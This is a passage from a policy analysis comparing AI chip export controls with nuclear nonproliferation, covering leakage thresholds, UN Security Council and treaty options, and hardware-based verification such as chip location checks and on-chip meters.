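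| Target's capacity to make its own | Widespread for basic machines | Growing in North Korea, with gaps | Growing in China, at high cost | High in China |
| Target's economic weight | Small to medium | Small to medium | Very large | Very large |

Chips look most controllable in the first row. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones with machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies owning 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

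In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls can cover. Citing Kemp's article, Milan (2025) writes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* that a plant for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Libya failed even with foreign help, and Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions. Export controls may therefore have slowed badly run programmes more than well-run ones.

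Large groups of chips are also easier to find than centrifuges. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, too little for infrared cameras to pick out, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A secret plant of 500 square metres would need only 80 kilowatts. The world's first 15 million H100e needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate, 20,000 H100e would need at least 13 megawatts, over 150 times as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, though power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling.

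*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are harder to detect in a port than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive. But centrifuge rotors aren't radioactive either, and customs officers have had to look for rotors for decades.

Civilian use is a bigger problem for controls on AI than for controls on nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system could help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is, since Wood and his co-authors calculate that a centrifuge plant big enough to fuel one power reactor could make material for dozens of bombs a year. But inspectors can at least measure whether the plant's uranium is enriched to 4 per cent or 90 per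 cent, and no comparable measurement of a chip or a model's weights would show whether the owner means harm.

### A fixed amount and a moving one

The biggest difference between weapons technology and AI is how much a buyer needs. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, as one "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that it isn't the minimum for a bomb. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms where the IAEA uses 8. But the IAEA's figure for highly enriched uranium has not changed since 1980, because the physics of a bomb hasn't changed.

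Old equipment can therefore be good enough for a government that wants its first bomb. The best centrifuges of the early 2000s did up to a hundred times as much work as early models, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. But Wood and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 P1 centrifuges, the first Pakistani type, could produce 90 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year from reactor-grade material. That contains 81 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over three significant quantities.

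Suppose a government orders parts for 20,000 P1 centrifuges and export controls stop 90 per cent of them. The remaining 2,000 machines could produce a significant quantity, roughly enough material for a bomb, in under four months. If the controls stopped 97.5 per cent, the remaining 500 machines would need about fifteen months. Better enforcement can therefore delay the point at which the government has enough material for its first bomb. After that, further denial can limit the size of its arsenal but can't reverse what it has already achieved.

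No fixed number of chips is enough for a country racing at the frontier, because the value of its chips depends on how many its rivals have, and rivals keep buying more. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The next table assumes that the stock starts at 20 million H100e and triples each year for three more years. It compares a rival that smuggles in 600,000 H100e once with a small group that wants to train one particular model.

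| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100e) | 20 million | 60 million | 180 million | 540 million |
| Share held by the 600,000 smuggled H100e | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Smuggled H100e needed to keep a 3% share | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 16.2 million |
| H100s the small group needs for its model | 20,000 | 7,900 | 3,100 | 1,250 |

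The rival has to triple its smuggled stock every year just to keep its share. Its old chips still work, but they matter less to the race each year. The small group's task gets easier every year, even without newer chips.

The last row uses a model from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money spent on computing, f_h gives the number of calculations that money buys, and f_a gives the performance *p* of a model trained with that many calculations. Better hardware improves f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

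"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimates that between 2012 and 2022 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of image recognition every nine months. The table applies that rate to a training run that takes 20,000 H100s about five months. After three years and seven months, matching that run in five months would take fewer than 758 H100s, so a Chinese company could rent enough at one foreign data centre without exceeding the limit in the November 2026 rule. Language models may improve at a different rate, so the dates are only illustrative.

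At $25,000 each, 20,000 H100s cost $500 million. If computing per dollar also doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, the same training capacity would cost about $11 million after three years. Few terrorist groups could raise $500 million, but some might raise $11 million.

### How much leakage is tolerable?

When a rival is at the frontier, a government should measure leakage as a share of the world's computing power and check whether that share is growing. The 600,000 smuggled H100e in the table would be a serious breach in the first year and a minor one by the third. If the world's stock grew by only half each year, however, those chips would still give the rival a 2 per cent share after one year and 1.3 per cent after two, so smuggled chips would stay useful for longer and accumulate.

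The timing of a leak can matter more than the share of chips that eventually leaks. Pilz and colleagues note that a small lead can bring very large rewards when AI systems compete directly, as in trading or law. A rival might win such a contest with a temporary supply of chips, and could keep the gains after the chips were obsolete.

The relative view also fails if more performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing from a more accurate one. If a military use of AI has a similar ceiling, a rival needs only enough chips to reach it, which makes the question much more like the one about centrifuges.

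A national leakage rate is almost useless for judging the risk from the small group. In the table, the world adds 40 million H100e in the first year. A leak of 1 per cent might satisfy a government worried about China, but those 400,000 chips would be enough for about fifty projects of 7,900 chips each. Most would probably go to ordinary companies, so the total is a poor measure of the danger. Officials would learn more by looking for the largest cluster whose owner or use nobody can account for.

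Even perfect control of training chips might not stop the group, because it could download or steal a trained model and run it on far fewer chips than training requires. For this kind of user, one leak of weights can be enough, just as one working centrifuge plant is enough for a first bomb. The model could also come from outside the US. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama as the world's most popular open family.

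Chip controls can still give the world time to prepare. Because of the performance effect, large developers usually reach a dangerous ability first. If a leading company trains a dangerous model with 20,000 chips today, and a small group can get only 1,250, everyone else has about three years' warning, according to the table. They could use that time to fix software vulnerabilities or improve screening of DNA orders. The warning helps only if the developer recognises the danger and keeps the weights secure. Pilz and colleagues also warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology.

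A falling threshold would complicate inspections. The IAEA uses its significant quantities to decide how often to inspect a site, and Moore points out that halving the figure for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections. An AI inspectorate that used a number of chips as its threshold might have to lower it by more than half every year.

### Are chips like fissile material?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both take great skill and resources to make. The paper also argues that the amount of computing used to train a model largely determines what it can do, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and scores on standard tests. Unlike algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects that officials can count, license and inspect.

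Chips might be easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers could program them to report their location or stop working in a restricted country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper, extends the comparison by proposing that only states with verified safeguards be allowed to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

Models trained with more computing tend to be better, but this correlation is not enough to support Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because the amount of computing needed for a given ability can fall. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. No comparable improvement has reduced the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 needed for a nuclear weapon.

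They are also mainly concerned with keeping chips from terrorist groups and small hostile states. Between superpowers, they expect the threat of sabotage to be a stronger restraint than chip controls. Yet their example of enforcement involves a company in Singapore that sends chips on to China. A control that slows China adequately could still leak far too many chips to stop a terrorist group, as the numbers above show.

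AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology with no input as controllable as plutonium or enriched uranium. Taiwanese, Dutch and American firms dominate the chip industry for now, but China can catch up, and smugglers already get around the controls. The article adds that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Export controls can therefore delay the spread of AI but can't prevent it.

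The article is right about general use and gradual value, but its argument about inputs is weaker. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult, and a state that can mine ordinary uranium still has to build or buy centrifuges. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips are currently harder to copy than centrifuges. If Kemp is right, nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge, while China still struggles to match TSMC. Smuggling doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since the Khan network sold centrifuges for years.

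Business leaders disagree just as sharply. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons "stupid", while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). Both have commercial interests, because Nvidia wants to sell those chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

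Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something from seeing why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That seems right. Chips resemble centrifuges closely enough for licensing and end-use checks to make sense, but governments shouldn't expect to find a fixed number of chips that is safe.

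### Does constraint still work better than coercion?

UN sanctions constrained their targets more often than they changed the targets' policies. The chip controls fit this pattern, but they have hardly tested whether restrictions can change China's policies, because the United States hasn't told China what it would have to do to have all the controls lifted.

There is better evidence that the controls constrain China. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC spends 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC to make comparable chips, and that the share of its chips that work is reportedly only about a third of TSMC's. Smuggled servers also sell at a premium. On the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's scale, higher costs and a change of strategy could rate 4 out of 5, even if China's best models were no further behind.

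The finding therefore carries over to AI, except that chip controls have to keep working, because a rival can start closing the gap as soon as it gets enough chips. An embargo that delays a country's first bomb by two years has achieved something lasting, even if it later collapses. The chip controls are worth continuing only if the gap matters. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that future progress will come mainly from useful applications, and that controls on the best chips make less sense if so.

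### Can threats deter states that depend on the United States?

Miller found that the threat of American sanctions deterred dependent states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Kemp's comments in an interview with MIT News are consistent with this. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not build bombs, and he thinks most such states valued their economic and security ties more than a weapon.

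The finding does not hold for China, which has the world's second-largest economy and can retaliate. In April 2025, it restricted exports of several rare earths after new American tariffs. China also had a large AI industry before the chip controls began, so the United States could no longer deter it from starting one.

The finding seems to hold for countries that chips pass through. Malaysia wants American chips for its own data centres and introduced export permits under American pressure. A government in that position gives up little by stopping smugglers. Persuading it not to develop AI at all would be much harder because AI has so many civilian uses, whereas most states could give up nuclear weapons without losing a profitable industry.

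American influence over these countries also depends on their having nowhere else to buy chips. If Huawei could supply Malaysian data centres with competitive ones, the threat of losing access to Nvidia's would be much weaker.

### Are laws still easier to pass than to enforce?

Under Resolution 1540, states reported laws faster than they showed they could enforce them. Wood and colleagues warned in 2008 that poorer countries would find the resolution's requirements hard to carry out. The same gap exists for chip export controls, even in the United States, which has rewritten its rules repeatedly since 2022 while the Bureau of Industry and Security has had little money to enforce them.

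Restrictions on chips could be easier to enforce in one respect, because fewer governments have to enforce them well. A ban on pumps needs competent officials wherever a firm makes suitable pumps. Most advanced chips pass through a handful of manufacturers, and most end up with five large American companies. If those companies keep good records, investigators can concentrate on the other 29 per cent, which would be the equivalent of about 6 million H100 chips out of 20 million. That amount is still large and grows every year.

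Other governments' laws are also less reliable without a Security Council order. Singapore, for example, can prosecute a dealer for fraud but decline to enforce an American export control. The finding therefore holds for AI, and the lack of an international duty makes the problem worse.

### Does monitoring still depend on the major powers?

The finding that Security Council vetoes can end monitoring does not carry over to AI in its original form, because nobody needs the Council's permission to monitor chips outside China. A Russian veto closed the UN's expert panel on North Korea, and Russia and China together blocked the revival of its panel on Iran. Neither country can veto an American end-use check in Malaysia or a newspaper investigation. Epoch AI also publishes an open database of chip imports, built from customs and production data.

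But outsiders need local cooperation to enter a building. Malaysia can help American investigators or tell them that it has seen no credible evidence. The investigators have almost no access inside China. Satellite images may show a large data centre, but not the serial numbers on its chips. An agreement that limited what China does with its own chips would need Chinese consent to inspections, just as the Council needed Russian and Chinese consent to keep its panels.

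### Will China build substitutes?

North Korea and Iran learned to make some of the goods that sanctions denied them. This finding applies even more strongly to China, which has far more engineers and money, and a huge home market. Brookings reports that Zhipu, a Chinese company, built its GLM-5 model entirely with Chinese chips. Just Security reports that Huawei is also working on ways to run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, on other companies' chips.

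Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that users will get around any single point of control. That is probably true over a long enough period, but a substitute chip has to meet a higher standard than a substitute centrifuge. Iran's centrifuges only had to enrich enough uranium, not keep up with those of Urenco, the European enrichment company. Huawei's chips have to compete with whatever Nvidia sells that year, and Huawei has to make enough of them to matter.

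Suppose a Chinese chip is half as fast as Nvidia's, and both chips double in speed over two years. The Chinese chip is then much faster than before but still half as fast as Nvidia's. Manufacturing capacity matters as much as chip speed, since a company with enough chips and electricity can often use two slow chips in place of one fast one.

A slower chip may still be good enough for a small group or a state that wants one capable model. If China began exporting such chips in large numbers, American controls on Nvidia would no longer keep those buyers from getting the chips they need, even if Nvidia's were still much faster.

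## Could the Security Council or a treaty bind states on AI chips?

American export controls bind firms under US jurisdiction, but they don't oblige Malaysia to stop smuggled servers from leaving or China to turn them back. A Security Council decision could impose those duties on all 193 UN members, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions under Chapter VII. China could veto an embargo on its own chip imports, and the United States could veto a limit on its own data centres. Permanent members can also use the veto to protect other countries. If the Council proposed to punish Malaysia for letting chips through to China, China would probably block the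 proposal because Chinese buyers would lose the most.

### What the veto leaves

The Council can still act against a weaker state, and it has already done so with North Korea. The machinery ban in Resolution 2397 covers computers and integrated circuits, so every UN member must refuse to sell North Korea an Nvidia server. The Council evidently wasn't thinking of AI when it passed the resolution in 2017. Adding AI chips to the lists for Iran would be harder, because the committee in charge has not been able to meet.

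The Council could also impose a general duty modelled on Resolution 1540, for example by ordering every state to license large data centres, check who rents them and forbid unlicensed groups to train models above a certain size. The order would name no country, so it would not target any permanent member. But private companies do most of the leading work on AI, and a company acting with its government's authority is not a non-state actor under Resolution 1540. OpenAI or DeepSeek would therefore be exempt from the ban as soon as its government licensed it. The permanent members might accept the order for that reason, but it would then do nothing to slow a race between them. States would probably also enforce it as unevenly as they have enforced Resolution 1540.

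Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI technology. Its "related materials" include technology on national control lists that could help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The United States has advanced AI chips on its list, so a lawyer could argue that states must keep them from a group that wants to design a pathogen. That argument is weak for general-purpose chips, but it would be stronger for models trained specifically to design pathogens, if a government listed them.

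### What the Council has done on AI

So far the Council has mostly heard briefings on AI. The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea's president chaired a debate on 24 September 2025, which Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) previewed as the main event of the country's month-long Council presidency.

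On 23 September 2026 France brought the heads of three AI companies to the Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, systems to verify the results and a way to report serious accidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted shared standards, and secure channels for warning governments about new threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, urged governments to set up binding international frameworks (Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

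Amodei's ban comes closest to something the Council could order. On its own it would add little, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit private groups from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use. Duties on the companies that build or host the models, such as testing them before release, would be new.

The permanent members disagreed about whether the UN should make rules at all. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). China's ambassador wanted more cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of using a monopoly to keep their technological lead, so he would be very unlikely to vote to extend the American chip controls to all states. Russia's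 delegate said each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, while the French foreign minister called for common rules within the UN. The meeting ended without an international agreement or a shared limit on the pace of development (RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Axios reported the next day that Washington had announced a channel for such incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Such a channel could help in a crisis, but it doesn't limit what AI systems the two countries train or how many chips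 they buy.

If the two governments ever agreed on limits, the Council could become useful again by making their agreement compulsory for all other states with a single vote, much as Resolution 2231 endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. Snapback, which lets one permanent member restore sanctions over the objections of the others, would be harder to copy. Russia and China accepted this when Iran was the target, but in an AI agreement the United States and China would each be letting the other impose UN sanctions on them.

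### A treaty among the chipmaking countries

A treaty does not need a Security Council vote, but it binds only the states that join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes IAEA safeguards a condition for nuclear exports. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the standards of a new International AI Agency.

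Each member would also have to regulate its own AI developers, track its chips and prevent excessively risky training runs. In return, it could keep buying chips and would know that no country with looser rules could use chips to undercut it.

Only a few governments have to join a treaty at the start. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on only one to three companies, all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea.

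To find breaches, the agreement would give every advanced chip an identification number and record each change of owner in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. If a chip went missing, its last registered holder would be held responsible. Inspectors would check random samples. If a data centre had secretly sold 300 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who looked for 100 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had sold only 10, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

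A country that broke the rules would lose its supply of new chips until it complied again. Belfield argues that this would hurt quickly because chips go out of date too fast to stockpile. The penalty would work much better against the United Arab Emirates, which wants a large AI industry and has to import its chips, than against China. Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing controls and Western fears of espionage. But China would at least know from the agreement what it would have to do to buy advanced chips.

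Belfield accepts that countries outside the agreement might resent it, as they resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and that it would encourage smuggling and home-grown substitutes. Belfield considered smuggling small at the time and expected bipartisan support in Washington to keep the controls in place. But Epoch AI later estimated that smuggling was substantial, and President Trump has since agreed to sell China the H200. Withholding chips is a weak penalty if the main supplier will sell them to countries outside the agreement.

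### A worldwide limit on training

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt all AI training above a certain amount of computing. It would have to bind every country with large data centres, including the United States and China, and through them the chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers.

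They mention a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, which regulatory proposals often cite. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that, so the ceiling would bar developers from repeating a training run from several years ago. An expert panel would have to revise the ceiling as training methods improved. It could test new models broadly and lower the ceiling whenever one matched an older model's performance but took less computing to train.

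Members would gain mainly because their rivals had stopped too, so a government would have to believe that the danger was serious and that the others weren't cheating. The system would use a chip registry, identity checks on customers, audits and reviews of computing logs to detect cheating. Some chips would stop automatically after a set number of operations. If these measures failed, regulators could seize illegal chips or fine the data centre. Those penalties might work on a company, but a government running the forbidden project itself would not fine its own data centre.

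| | American export controls | Council duty on the model of 1540 | Secure Chips Agreement | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Firms and people within American reach | All UN members | States that join | Every state with large data centres, if it is to work |
| What participants gain | Continued trade with the United States | Control over unlicensed groups | Access to advanced chips | Assurance that rivals have stopped |
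| How breaches come to light | End-use checks, investigations, tips | Mostly states' own reports | Registry, audits, agency monitoring | Registry, customer checks, logs, audits |
| What follows a breach | Fines, prison, blacklisting | No automatic penalty | No new chips until the state complies | Automatic shutdown, seizures, fines |

### Can the chips do the policing?

Both treaty proposals rely partly on technical checks that would still work when officials are too few or unwilling. The most developed one verifies a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond,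 so:

maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay it but not speed it up.

The method has gaps. A chip that never connects to the internet sends no reply, and someone who extracts a chip's secret key could move the chip elsewhere and answer from a cheap device left in Malaysia. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, so the method wouldn't detect a Beijing company renting a chip in Malaysia.

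It is now hard to argue that tracking chips is technically impossible. Researchers have already demonstrated this kind of check on the H100, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that location requirements were untested and perhaps unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that they could comply, though the company hasn't confirmed his account. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where chips are (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

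Checks on what a chip is doing are less advanced. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a scale from ready for use to speculative. The table lists five.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Ready | Misses chips that companies own and run themselves |
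| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Ready for rough detection | Can't separate AI training from climate modelling |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Ready if the provider cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting | Near-term | Customers can split a job between providers |
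| Meters inside the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Most of the checks that are ready depend on a cloud company's cooperation. An agreement between rivals would need meters to record chip use, or chips that cannot run without a valid licence, and both are years away. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to help find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's firmware might falsify the counts.

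Time is a bigger obstacle to adding security hardware to chips than space. One design that Ansari describes would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips in use have the hardware. If companies started now, they would finish between about 2032 and 2034, by which time a handful of allied countries may no longer dominate chipmaking.

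Chips sold in the meantime would have no meters. If the world's stock of computing power kept tripling every year, those older chips would make up only a ninth of it two years after all new chips had meters. That share might be tolerable in an agreement between large powers, but a small group could still buy all the unmetered chips it needed.

### Backdoors, tampering and cost

If a chip needs a licence to run, whoever signs the licence controls whether it runs. In July 2025, while Congress was considering location tracking for chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that it had built any. Chinese military planners would have even more reason to distrust a chip that an American company designed to shut down without a licence.

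Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how rivals might trust such hardware. They cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and doubt that a commercial design would satisfy everyone. The two sides could design a security processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each chip could carry two processors, one from each side, and lock whenever the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. That would add $1,250 to the cost of a $25,000 chip, which most buyers could probably afford.

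Tampering is harder to rule out. A factory could build a flaw into the processors, or a data centre could alter them after delivery. Aarne and Petrie would put representatives of each side in the factories, give customers a random selection of chips and take about one device in a thousand apart for testing. The chance of catching at least one of *n* altered devices is then:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This gives 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices and 1 per cent for ten. A state that wanted a large secret cluster would run a serious risk of detection. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need to alter only one device to get a powerful model out of the protected system, and sampling would almost never find that device.

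Ansari recommends hardware that shows when someone has opened it, like the seals that IAEA inspectors use, because no hardware will withstand every attack by a determined state. A broken seal helps only if inspectors are allowed back to see it and other governments then act.

### What Congress may require

American law may soon require the simplest of these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act and two other measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress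 still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. The Trump administration had given technical advice on the measures but had not endorsed them by 11 November (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. Eastland reports that it would give American officials a period to persuade allies to tighten their own rules, and then require the administration to apply American controls abroad. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of these machines, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Netherlands has no international duty to stop those sales, so Washington would have to pressure the company itself.

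Another bill is meant to improve detection without new hardware. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people who gave original information about illegal exports could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. An accountant at a front company whose information led to a $200 million fine could receive $20 million to $60 million.

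None of these bills would let the United States switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced processors need a licence to operate, and that each one check its licence before connecting. Foreign data centres would then need continued US approval to use chips they had already paid for, and some might buy from Huawei instead.
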